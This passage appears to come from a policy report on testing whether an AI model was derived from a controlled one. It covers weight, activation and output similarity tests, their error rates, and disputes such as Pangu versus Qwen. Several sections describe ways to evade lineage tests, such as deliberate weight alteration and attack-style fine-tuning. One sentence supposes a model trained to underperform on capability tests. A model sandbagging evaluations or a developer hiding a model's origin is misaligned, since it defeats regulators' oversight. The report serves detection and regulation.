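The tests give different results for the first version partly because they serve different purposes. Those in SB 1047 and the EU guidelines determine which company is responsible for the model. The modifier takes on duties if the model counts as new; otherwise, they stay with the original developer. The export rule governed whether the weights could leave the country, regardless of who had modified them. A plant breeder always wants a new variety to count as independent, but a company that fine-tunes a model may be better off if the law treats its work as a minor change to someone else's model.

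Only the export rule and the earlier California draft handle the second version satisfactorily. Both depend on whether the model was made from a restricted one, and neither requires a minimum amount of change. The other tests exclude the second version because it cost little to make, although it is probably the more dangerous of the two.

### What computing power measures, and what it misses

The Bureau gave several reasons for using computing power. Models with the same design generally perform better with more computing power, so the Bureau considered it a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. Developers also set a computing budget before they start, so they can tell in advance whether a rule will apply to them. Finally, a high limit exempts most companies. The European Commission also wanted this, since it did not think every fine-tune should count as a new model.

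These are good reasons for using computing power to decide which original models to regulate, but much weaker reasons for using it to measure how much a modified model differs from its original. As the British delegate said of plants in 1991, even a few changes can have a large effect. The Bureau itself noted that anyone with a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards. Merging two models, or pruning one, may take almost no training, so the one-third test would rarely detect either.

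The proxy also weakens over time, because developers learn to get more from the same computing power. The Bureau acknowledged this when it said that the best private models were ahead of open ones partly because of unpublished improvements in method. It promised to consider better measures as they became available. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the limits on computing operations from 2027.

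A relative limit such as one-third adjusts automatically as models grow, but it gives the most room to those who modify the largest models. A company that modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations can use almost 10^26 more before the Commission presumes that it has made a new model. That is almost ten times the 10^25 operations at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Small changes can also add up, as they can with plants. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the computing power used to train the model they received, and regulators judge each step separately, none of them passes the one-third limit, even though the last model has had about 2.2 times as much training as the original.

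Like a count of backcrosses, a relative limit measures what someone did rather than what resulted, and it can mislead when a skilled person achieves more with less. It also depends on records. The export rule explains how to calculate the operations for a simple network. Running one piece of training data through a model with *N* weights takes about 2*N* operations, and adjusting the weights afterwards takes about 4*N*. For *D* pieces of data, then,

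training operations = 6*ND*

A model with 500 billion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 33 trillion pieces of text. An inspector who finds an unexplained model on a server can get *N* by counting its weights. But the file does not normally show how much data the model was trained on, or how much of that training came after someone copied it from another model. The developer's records would show both, if they haven't been falsified. A company that modified a model lawfully has little reason to hide its records, but someone who stole a controlled model can claim to have trained it from scratch.

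## How similarity between AI models is measured (2023 to 2026)

An inspector who cannot rely on a developer's training records has to examine the model itself. Since 2023, researchers have developed lineage tests that compare a suspect model with the one it may have come from. Most require both models' weights, and a few require only their answers.

The weight tests depend on how training starts. A developer fills a new model with random numbers, which training then adjusts. If two developers start from different random numbers, their finished weights do not match, even if they use the same design and training text. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested this on four small models, one for each combination of two random starts and two sets of training text. They found matching weights only between models with the same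 random start, regardless of training text. Tong et al., in *SeedPrints*, likewise report that the random start leaves a trace that lasts through long training. A model fine-tuned from a stolen one therefore inherits a pattern that an independently trained model would almost never have by chance.

### Comparing weights directly

The simplest test lists both models' weights in the same order and calculates their cosine similarity:

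cosine similarity = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the weights at position *i* in the two models. Identical lists score 1. Two unrelated lists of half a million random numbers usually score within about 0.003 of zero.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that samples the weights of models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. A compressed copy of the model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original but only 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. A lightly fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 0.9998 against its parent. DNA comparisons don't have a baseline this close to zero, because even unrelated lettuce varieties share many DNA bands as members of the same species.

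Adding random noise to a model's weights lowers their cosine similarity to the originals slowly. If the noise's typical size is *r* times that of the weights, the expected similarity is 1/√(1 + *r*²), which is 0.96 for *r* = 0.3 and 0.71 for *r* = 1. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise at *r* = 1 to part of two models' weights, the models' scores on a multiple-choice exam fell from 54% and 50% to 26% and 27%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Their cosine similarity to the originals was still far above that of an unrelated pair.

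A different test compares summaries of the weights. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use four tables of weights from each layer's attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones. They calculate the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its numbers are spread, and follow it from the first layer to the last. They then rescale each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and correlate the two models' curves:

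*r* = (1/*L*) Σ *x*ₗ*y*ₗ

where *L* is the number of layers and *x*ₗ and *y*ₗ are the rescaled values at layer *l*. This works for models of different widths, and if the number of layers differs, the shorter curve can be stretched to fit. But it reduces billions of weights to a few hundred numbers at most, and the curves of unrelated models often have similar shapes. Most pairs in the study had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, so a moderately high value proves little.

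### Quantities that stay fixed when weights are rearranged

Cosine similarity can mislead even when no further training has taken place, because the thousands of internal units in each layer are in an arbitrary order. Reordering the units together with their connections leaves every answer the same, but a position-by-position comparison then pairs the wrong weights.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *HuRef*, avoid this by comparing products of weight tables. Suppose *W*₁ contains the weights leading into a layer's units and *W*₂ the weights leading out of them. Reordering the units turns these tables into *W*₁*P* and *P*ᵀ*W*₂, where *P* is the table that describes the new order. Since *PP*ᵀ cancels out,

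(*W*₁*P*)(*P*ᵀ*W*₂) = *W*₁*W*₂

Reordering the units does not change the product, so it does not affect the cosine similarity between two models' products. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), HuRef can also turn these products into an image so that people can compare models by eye.

HuRef does less well after long further training. Some of its developers addressed this with a newer test, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, describe. It has four steps:

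1. Find the tokens (words and fragments of words) that both models recognise, and take the list of numbers with which each model represents each token.
2. Match the positions in one model's lists to those in the other's, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. This reverses any reordering.
3. Apply the same pairing to two of the attention tables in every layer.
4. Score how well the paired tables correspond, and average the scores over all layers.

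AWM's fourth step uses a corrected version of a measure that researchers had earlier applied to the values models compute as they run. The whole comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

### Comparing what happens inside the models

That measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), and the test that made it prominent in this field is *REEF* (2024). A tester gives both models the same texts, perhaps 200 of them, and records their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. This produces a table for each model, with a row for each text and a column for each internal unit. After subtracting each column's average, the tester calculates

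CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where *X* and *Y* are the two tables and ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. A high value means that texts with similar activations in one model also tend to have similar activations in the other. The order of the units makes no difference, and the models can have different numbers of them.

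With few texts, however, the uncorrected measure is much too high. Every text is perfectly similar to itself in any model, and these self-comparisons can dominate the result. Two tables of random noise, each with *n* texts and *d* units, have an expected score of about *d*/(*n* + *d*), which is 0.95 for 200 texts and 4,096 units. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) reports that parts of a trained model scored 0.98 against parts of a smaller, untrained model. The corrected version leaves out the self-comparisons.

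The correction cannot remove the similarity that comes from shared training text, the AI counterpart of convergent breeding. This may help explain why REEF makes more errors than the best weight tests. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran REEF on 22 derivative models, with 34 models in the comparison. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 of the 22 and among the top three for 21. That is useful for finding suspects but would be a poor basis for a penalty. A newer method, *AttnDiff* (2026), changes one word in a prompt, records how each model's attention shifts, and compares the shifts with CKA.

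### From a similarity score to a p-value

The size of any of these scores doesn't by itself show how likely it is to arise by chance. A CKA of 0.95 can be pure noise. Unrelated models would be very unlikely to have a cosine similarity of even 0.02 over half a million weights. If the weights were independent random numbers, the chance of a score at least that high would be about 10⁻⁴⁵.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if the two models had been trained independently. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculate one by using the fact that the order of units is arbitrary. They shuffle the first model's units *T* times and measure each shuffled copy's similarity to the second model. If the models are independent, the original order should be no more similar than the shuffled ones. Leaving aside ties,

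p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (*T* + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To get smaller values without millions of shuffles, they match each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other and check whether the matches follow the original order. For *h* units, where unit *i* is matched to unit π(*i*), the rank correlation is

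*r* = 1 − 6Σ(π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

They convert this correlation into a p-value for each layer and combine the layers with a standard formula.

The approach can also improve a weak measure. An earlier study found that the plain distance between two models' weights was sometimes larger for related pairs than for unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues compared each distance with the distances for shuffled copies, and this comparison separated the related pairs they tested from the unrelated ones.

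If the second developer rearranged the units after training, the test still does not overstate the evidence that independent models are related, but it will probably miss a real link. The same researchers designed a more robust test for such cases. It matches the units twice, using two sets of activations that any rearrangement should affect in the same way, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Its results are not guaranteed to be true p-values, but they behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of independent models.

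Zhang and Goldstein use a different calculation, in a test called MDIR. They find the rotation that best aligns the two models' token representations, and then the reordering of units closest to that rotation. If *n* is the number of values that represent each token and *c* measures how closely the rotation matches the reordering, their estimate is

p ≈ *n*! × exp(−*c*²/2)

The factor *n*! accounts for the number of possible reorderings. For a small model with *n* = 896, *c* must exceed about 102 for the result to be significant. The paper gives 0.4*n* as a typical value of *c* for related models. Here that is 358, which makes the p-value about 10⁻²⁵⁶⁰⁰.

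An extremely small p-value is very strong evidence that two models are linked, but it does not measure how much of the original model remains. A model fine-tuned for an hour and one trained for months can both have p-values too small for a computer to store. A law that depends on the degree of change would still need a similarity score or some other measure of change.

### Tests that use only the models' answers

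An inspector may be able to question a model online without having its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, ask two models to continue the same short random prompts and count how often they choose the same first token:

μ = number of matching first tokens / number of prompts

The method does not use a fixed threshold for μ, because the rate of coincidental agreement depends on the models and the subject. Instead, it measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models known not to be its parents. The suspect counts as derived only if it agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often than with every control. The comparison uses a standard two-proportion test, adjusted for the number of controls, with an overall significance level of 5%.

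If a suspect agrees with the candidate on 32% of prompts and with the closest control on 30%, a test with 1,000 prompts does not flag the suspect, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. With 3,000 prompts, that probability falls to just under 5%, and the test flags the suspect. Using more prompts therefore detects more derivative models, but it also flags more independent models that slightly resemble the candidate.

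The researchers observed this on more than 600 models. On their larger benchmark, which included 383 derivative models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derivative models detected from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of accusations that were correct from 95% to 92%. With 3,000 prompts, the test missed 11% of derivative models on one benchmark and 18% on the other, and between 5% and 10% of the accusations were wrong.

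The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the accusations on the larger benchmark were correct. A medical model can look like a copy of another medical model if all the controls are general-purpose models. Plantum's proposal to compare a suspect plant with a representative group of varieties had the same problem.

*Stemma* (2026) is designed for an owner who has full access to the original model but can only query the suspect model. A company whose controlled model had been stolen would often be in this position. The method assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to avoid detection.

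A single unusual answer can sometimes be better evidence of copying than thousands of ordinary ones. In June 2024, developers accused the Llama3-V project of copying another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Zhang and Goldstein recount that part of the evidence came from questions about rare ancient Chinese inscriptions, which few models could be expected to read. Like the DNA evidence against the claimed parents of Blancanieves, this approach needs no similarity threshold.

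### How often the tests go wrong

The best weight tests have made no errors on the pairs their developers tried:

| Test | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Cutoff | Wrong accusations | Missed derivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 69 | 141 | A p-value, which the tester chooses | Equal to the chosen p-value, in theory | None |
| AWM | 60 | 90 | A score that allows at most 1% wrong accusations | None | None |
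| modelDNA | 13 | 107 | An estimated probability of 0.90 | None | None |

The cutoffs come from different kinds of evidence. That of Zhu and colleagues follows from probability theory, while the 1% rule for AWM requires a sample of unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir combine four measures into one probability, using a formula they fitted to artificial models. They set the cutoff high because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed one. Between 0.50 and 0.90, their tool reports a suggestive result and makes no accusation. The lowest score for a related pair was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. (They describe the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty, although 0.66 falls inside it.)

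These samples are too small to show that errors are rare enough for enforcement. A test that makes no errors on *n* independent pairs could still, with 95% confidence, have an error rate as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

That is 2.8% for 107 pairs, 3.3% for 90 and 21% for 13. The real uncertainty is greater because the same models appear in many pairs. At a false accusation rate of 2.8%, an inspector who screened 1,000 unrelated models would wrongly accuse 28 developers.

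The usual 5% significance level would also be too lenient. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same design and text but different random starts, and ran four tests at four stages of training. One of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which would have wrongly linked the models at the 5% level. About one such false result in 16 is expected by chance. A far stricter cutoff would still have detected all the related pairs in their main weight test, because their p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷.

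Zhang and Goldstein compared five tests on LeaFBench, a public set of models whose relationships are known. AUC in the table is the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen related pair higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | AUC | Related pairs detected with 1% wrong accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Responses of gradients (signals used in training) | 0.798 | 37.4% |
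| REEF (activations) | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| HuRef (products of weights) | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| Standard deviations of attention weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| MDIR (p-value) | 1.000 | 100% |

MDIR's developers ran this comparison, so an independent replication would be useful. Results also vary with the models in the sample. *Beyond QA Matching* reran REEF and reported AUCs of 0.97 and 0.95 in two comparisons, well above its score in the MDIR comparison.

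### Fine-tuning, further training and pruning

Ordinary fine-tuning barely affects the weight tests. In modelDNA's benchmark, fine-tunes by outside developers had estimated probabilities of at least 0.998. Versions that the original developers trained to follow instructions had probabilities as low as 0.94, presumably because that training changed the weights more. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found clear drops in cosine similarity and in HuRef's measure for some extensively fine-tuned models, but the scores on its own test stayed close to 1 for all of them.

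Long further training does not necessarily erase the link either. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 through another 750 billion tokens of training, 37.5% of Llama 2's original amount. Zhu and colleagues still detected the link, with a p-value too small for their software to represent. AWM distinguished related from unrelated models after up to 5.5 trillion additional tokens. Under the European one-third test, such a model could count as new even though its origin was still easy to detect.

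Pruning has less consistent effects. MDIR gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶'⁹¹⁸ for Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by pruning the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. The robust test of Zhu and colleagues could identify which layers of the larger model supplied each layer of the smaller one. But REEF's scores varied considerably among models made by pruning Llama 2, with or without further training. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tested another method and found that its accuracy on language models fell substantially with heavier pruning.

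Adding layers can defeat a test designed for models with the same number of layers. The developers of SOLAR 10.7B made its 48 layers from two overlapping sets of 24 layers from the 32-layer Mistral 7B. modelDNA reported no match and a difference in the number of layers, while MDIR identified both sets correctly. An inspector using only modelDNA might have missed that SOLAR was made almost entirely of copied parts.

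Deliberately altering a model can also lower some of its similarity scores without making it much less useful. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore combine several kinds of evidence and warn that their tool cannot rule out evasion. The error rates above mostly describe models whose developers were not trying to hide the models' origins.

### Merged and distilled models

Merging leaves a very clear trace. Most merging methods take a weighted average of the parents' weights, at least approximately, so a merged model *y* made from parents *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on satisfies

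*y* ≈ α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + …, with the shares α adding up to 1

Someone with samples of all these weights can solve for the shares. Bin Adil and Aamir did this for Monarch-7B, whose developer had published the recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three models, and recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. No plant test in this history has recovered the contributions of three parents so precisely.

The method depends on including a model's actual parents among the candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir analysed a descendant of Monarch-7B but left Monarch-7B out of the candidates, the calculation assigned a 44% share to one of its grandparents. That figure reflected shared ancestry, not a proportion in any recipe.

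It can also be hard to tell whether a model is a merge. Bin Adil and Aamir measure how much closer a mixture of candidates comes to the suspect than the best single candidate does. To classify a model as a merge, they require the mixture to reduce the remaining error by at least 30%, because an ordinary fine-tune with no second parent can show a reduction of about 25% by chance. Monarch-7B reached 22%, so the tool classified it as ambiguous even though the tool had recovered the correct shares.

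A distilled model need not contain any of the original's weights, so a test that compares weights can fail to detect the derivation. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation invisible to such tests, and Zhu and colleagues classify a distilled model as independent of the original. This report counts distilled models as derivatives, so a weight test would miss every one trained from new random weights.

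Many distilled models, however, start from an existing model's weights rather than from random numbers. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a model labelled "Distill-Qwen" among the relatives of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer can take Qwen's weights and train them on a different model's answers. A weight test can then detect the link to Qwen, but not to the model that supplied the answers.

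Tests on outputs might detect a distilled model's teacher, since the student has learned to imitate it. But Zhang and Goldstein point out that models of different origin can give nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions. Similar answers may therefore come from distillation, common training text or chance, and the tests described here cannot reliably tell which.

### A gap between families, a continuum within them

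The strongest tests of model weights leave a gap between the scores of pairs with a common origin and those of pairs without one, much as AFLP markers did for roses. On LeaFBench, MDIR sorted every pair the same way with any p-value cutoff from 0.001 down to 10⁻¹²⁵'¹⁰⁵, so there is no need to justify a particular cutoff within that range.

The way researchers choose pairs may make the gap look wider than it would in practice. In modelDNA's benchmark, Bin Adil and Aamir left out comparisons between a model and the wrong parent from the right family, such as a fine-tune of one version of Mistral 7B compared with a different version. This was reasonable because those models are related, but such comparisons are also the most likely to cause a dispute. When two candidates from the same family have nearly equal scores, their tool declares a tie.

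Like sister lines in plant breeding, two models that different companies separately fine-tune from the same public model are related, but neither came from the other. Zhu and colleagues count such pairs as dependent, and MDIR would also detect a link. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that MDIR cannot reconstruct a family tree or determine which of two related models is closer to a third. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) likewise argues that existing approaches often fail to tell related models apart.

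Similarity varies continuously within a model family. Correlations between the standard-deviation curves of different Qwen models ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which overlaps with the range for unrelated models. Output scores also overlap. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, two independently trained models gave answers closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama did, although Code Llama is descended from Llama 2. A cutoff on such a score would create the same problems as the lettuce cutoff.

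### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

The best-known accusation based on a similarity score concerned Pangu Pro MoE, a model Huawei released on 30 June 2025. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model process each token. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had made Pangu by converting Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B to a mixture-of-experts design and training it further.

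The evidence was that Pangu and Qwen had similar curves of standard deviations. For the four attention tables, the correlations between the two models were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. The paper compared twelve models and described this pair as a clear outlier. It also showed that an acknowledged conversion of an earlier Qwen model kept similar curves, and that other parts of Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B matched closely.

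Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the accusation the next day. The lab said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", in a statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It said it had developed and trained the model itself on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged referring to other open-source code, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, but using someone's code is different from using their weights. The Decoder reported that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained available.

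A correlation of 0.927 is high for this test, but the case was weaker than the paper's confident language suggested. Some pairs of Qwen models reached 0.9, so 0.927 was only slightly above the highest background values. HonestAGI had not announced a cutoff before looking at Pangu. Its paper also mentions p-values, but the usual calculation assumes that unrelated models have a correlation of zero. On this measure, models that nobody suspects of copying commonly score around 0.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003 if both models have 48 layers.

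Later research partly supports both sides. The test performed very well on LeaFBench, which makes the accusation harder to dismiss. But Zeng and colleagues, who developed AWM, warn that such statistics may produce false accusations. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in a comparison of 25 models and listed its origin as unclear.

It is also unclear whether any later test has settled the matter. Bin Adil and Aamir wrote in July 2026 that the international press had covered the dispute while no neutral party could repeat the analysis. They also said people argued about the 0.927 figure for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models. Huawei and Alibaba have both published their models' weights, so an independent laboratory could run several of the stronger tests. A significant result would show that the two models share an origin, and Huawei's training records could then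 help establish how that happened.

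## Applying the plant experience to a cutoff for controlled model weights

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between essentially derived varieties and AI models before this report. The nearest existing proposal concerns copyright. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who trains a model unlawfully on copyrighted books, then trains a series of later models, each on the answers of the one before. Eventually the output no longer resembles any book closely enough for a court to compare the two. The paper proposes that once a court has ruled that the original model's training infringed copyright, any model "principally derived" from it should be presumed tainted unless its developer proves otherwise.

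Mukherjee and Chang call a model principally derived if its developer started from the original's weights, merged them into another model, distilled the original, or took a material portion of the training data from the original's answers. They give no percentage. The developer can rebut the presumption with auditable records of independent training, or by showing it has removed the original's influence, for example by retraining from scratch on clean data. They would require the developer to persuade the court as well as produce evidence, and they point out that American patent law can already require this of a manufacturer accused of using a patented process.

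This resembles how breeders handle a suspicious DNA score, since the party that holds the records has to explain where its product came from. But the copyright proposal assumes the original model's training was wrongful, whereas a controlled model may be lawful but dangerous to pass on.

The United States briefly had a control of that kind in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled the models worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department soon lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts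 export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). If a rule lists models by name, regulators need a way to decide whether it also covers an altered copy under another name.

### A plant-style procedure

A regulator that borrowed from the breeders' experience could proceed as follows:

1. Specify the measure exactly (which weights, which formula, which software) and collect reference models.
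2. Run the measure on models with a known common origin and on models that developers trained independently, and set the cutoff from both.
3. Require the developer of any model that scores above the cutoff to show where it came from.
4. Check the developer's training records against the model, and test which of the controlled model's dangerous capabilities it retains.
5. When a better measure comes along, run it on the same reference models and set the cutoff again.

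A dispute in South Korea shows why the regulator needs independent models as well as known relatives. On 1 January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a start-up, claimed that its rival Upstage had made its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. The evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the values passing through each layer.

The company then revised its conclusion. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* adds a comparison with Phi, a model that Microsoft developed independently, and Phi also reaches about 0.99 against both Solar and GLM. LayerNorm weights typically start at 1 and stay mostly positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. If two unrelated lists have the same average *m* and standard deviation *s*, then

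expected cosine similarity ≈ *m*² / (*m*² + *s*²)

which is 0.99 when the standard deviation is a tenth of the average. When Sionic AI subtracted each list's average before comparing, the similarity between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. INTELLECT-3, an acknowledged fine-tune of GLM, stayed close to 1. The correction does much the same as leaving out the DNA bands that every lettuce carries.

A regulator looking only at GLM and its known fine-tune would have seen a score of almost 1.00 and might have chosen a cutoff of 0.95. Solar and Phi would both have scored above that cutoff on their best-matching layers. A low corrected score doesn't show that a model is independent either, because the LayerNorm weights in this comparison make up less than 0.0002% of Solar. Sionic AI recommended testing with HuRef and REEF, which use much more of the model.

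Validating a cutoff also requires many independent models. To show with 95% confidence that a test wrongly flags independent models as derivatives less than 1% of the time, a regulator needs 299 independent pairs without a single error. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. The largest set used for the weight tests described earlier had 141. Few companies have trained large models from scratch, so a regulator might have to train hundreds of small ones and hope that the results carry over to large ones. A test whose error rate follows from probability theory needs less of this validation, though someone still has to check its assumptions.

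The known relatives should include models altered to hide their origin. *Neural Lineage* (2024) distinguishes ordinary fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a new task, from fine-tuning as an attack, which aims to defeat ownership tests without making the model worse at its original task. A reference set of only ordinary fine-tunes would understate how many smuggled copies the test misses.

Changing the measure can be harder than it was for maize, where halving the distances converted one threshold into the other. The LayerNorm scores have no such conversion, because a raw similarity of 0.99 gives almost no information about the similarity after the averages are subtracted. The regulator would have to replace the old cutoff with a new one set using the stored models. ISF advised maize breeders to keep their reference lines for this reason. A store of controlled models would need strong security,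 since anyone who stole it would have the controlled weights and would not need a derivative.

### What the developer has to show

Upstage answered the accusation the next day. Its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, according to Digital Today. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute ended within days, with a public apology and technical verification. No law had shifted the burden of proof to Upstage, but the company was competing for a place in a government programme to build independent Korean models, and the first results were due that month.

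On 15 January the government itself disqualified another team in the programme, Naver Cloud, whose model contained a vision encoder, the component that converts images into numbers, with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. *Will Naver's Sovereign Model Address the Technological Sovereignty Controversy?* (Lee, 2026) reports that an analysis had found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between Naver's encoder and Qwen's. However, the ministry did not cite a similarity cutoff. It required every team to train its model from newly initialized weights, and ten outside specialists reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

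The ministry's rule concerned only the act of derivation. That suits a contest for homegrown models, where reusing foreign weights defeats the purpose even if the rest of the model is original. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and had made minimal use of Qwen's. Asia Business Daily reports that the ministry disregarded this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. A rule for controlled weights should state beforehand what amount of borrowed material matters and how long a developer has to answer.

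The developer should also have to account for only the model's origin, since it knows how it trained the model. It has no comparable advantage in judging whether the model is dangerous, so the regulator should have to prove the danger. Israel's plant statute doesn't make this distinction, and the breeder of Blancanieves had to answer both questions.

Developers can falsify training records, but reviewers can test the records by restarting training from one checkpoint and seeing whether the result comes close to the next. If a developer has saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating ten of the intervals takes about 1% of the original training compute. Reviewers should choose most of these intervals from early in training, when a model goes from random weights to competence, because someone who started from stolen weights has to invent that part of the record.

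### Six models and three questions

Suppose the law controls a model because the model can find and exploit software flaws. For each of six cases, an inspector asks how similar the weights are, whether the developer used the controlled model, and whether the new model retains the dangerous capability. In the case of the two fine-tunes, the law controls one and the inspector is examining the other.

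| Model under examination | Are the weights similar? | Did its developer use the controlled model? | Does it retain the dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune | Yes, very | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Version with long further training | Less so, but the link is detectable | Yes | Probably |
| Merge of the controlled model with another | Yes, usually to both parents | Yes, as one of two sources | Depends on the recipe |
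| Distilled student trained from scratch | No | Yes, through its answers | Probably in part |
| Separate fine-tune of the same open base | Yes, very | No | Unknown |
| Fine-tune with the dangerous capability removed | Yes, very | Yes | No, if the removal worked |

A lightly fine-tuned model is the easy case, but counting how many weights have changed would still be a mistake. In the Korean comparison, fine-tuning changed more than 90% of the LayerNorm values in INTELLECT's first three layers, yet each layer's pattern still matched GLM's almost perfectly.

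If a model is trained much further, its weights may change so much that a fixed similarity cutoff no longer identifies it as a derivative. A p-value can still show the common origin, but it doesn't measure the amount of change. Under plant law, the original breeder's rights stop covering a variety once it is no longer predominantly derived from the original. For a controlled model, whether the dangerous capability remains is a better criterion than how much of the original remains, because long training in medicine, for example, might leave the model's hacking skills intact.

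Evidence of lineage is useful even if inspectors can test for the dangerous capability. They could control every model that has the capability, whatever its origin, but the tests are slow and can miss it, particularly if the developer has trained the model to perform badly on them. The regulator already knows what the original model can do and may presume, until someone shows otherwise, that a close descendant can do the same. Lineage also matters when the offence is the unauthorised transfer itself.

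Under UPOV's 2023 notes, an equal mixture of two parents has no initial variety. If a rule for model weights copied this, anyone could evade the controls on a model by merging it in equal parts with another. Mukherjee and Chang avoid this problem by treating a merged model as derived from any of its parents, without requiring a majority share. They would also examine a large model's components separately, which would have suited the case of Naver's encoder.

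A similarity score is a poor measure of how much of a controlled model went into a merge. Most useful merges combine fine-tunes of a common base. Suppose each fine-tune moved the weights by 2% of their overall size, in unrelated directions. A merge containing 10% of the controlled model would then score about 0.9997 against it, and one containing 90% would score above 0.9999. If the inspector has the base model and subtracts its weights from both models being compared, the scores become 0.11 and 0.99. The second comparison is far more informative, but the inspector would still have to test what a merge with a 10% share can do.

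**The distilled student** produces the sharpest disagreement. Weight tests cannot detect it, yet it may have learned many of the original model's skills. An inspector would need evidence from the training data, or many unusual answers that the two models share. A rule based on such evidence also needs a minimum level of reliance on the original model's answers, because answers from popular models now appear on the public web and end up in other developers' training data.

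It is unclear whether a control on weights should cover this student model at all. Its developer may only have paid to query the original model, without ever holding the original model's weights. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay on the June order, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when it answers a prompt from abroad. If it doesn't, a ban on exporting weights leaves distillation largely unregulated, and regulators have to limit access to the model instead.

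**Two fine-tunes of one open base** correspond to sister lines in lettuce. If each fine-tune again changes the weights by 2%, two independent fine-tunes have a cosine similarity of 0.9996. If the second developer had instead started from the controlled fine-tune and made an equally large change, the similarity would be 0.9998. Nobody could enforce a cutoff between those two values. If the tester first subtracts the base weights from both models, however, the independent pair scores about 0 and the derived pair 0.71.

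In theory, subtraction makes an otherwise impossible distinction fairly easy. But two companies that fine-tune the same base model on similar data may shift its weights in similar directions, just as breeders with the same goals change plants in similar ways. The regulator would therefore need reference pairs of such models, which most published tests count as related. *Neural Lineage* treats identifying a model's parent and deciding whether a model is a pirated copy as different tasks, and this case requires identifying the parent.

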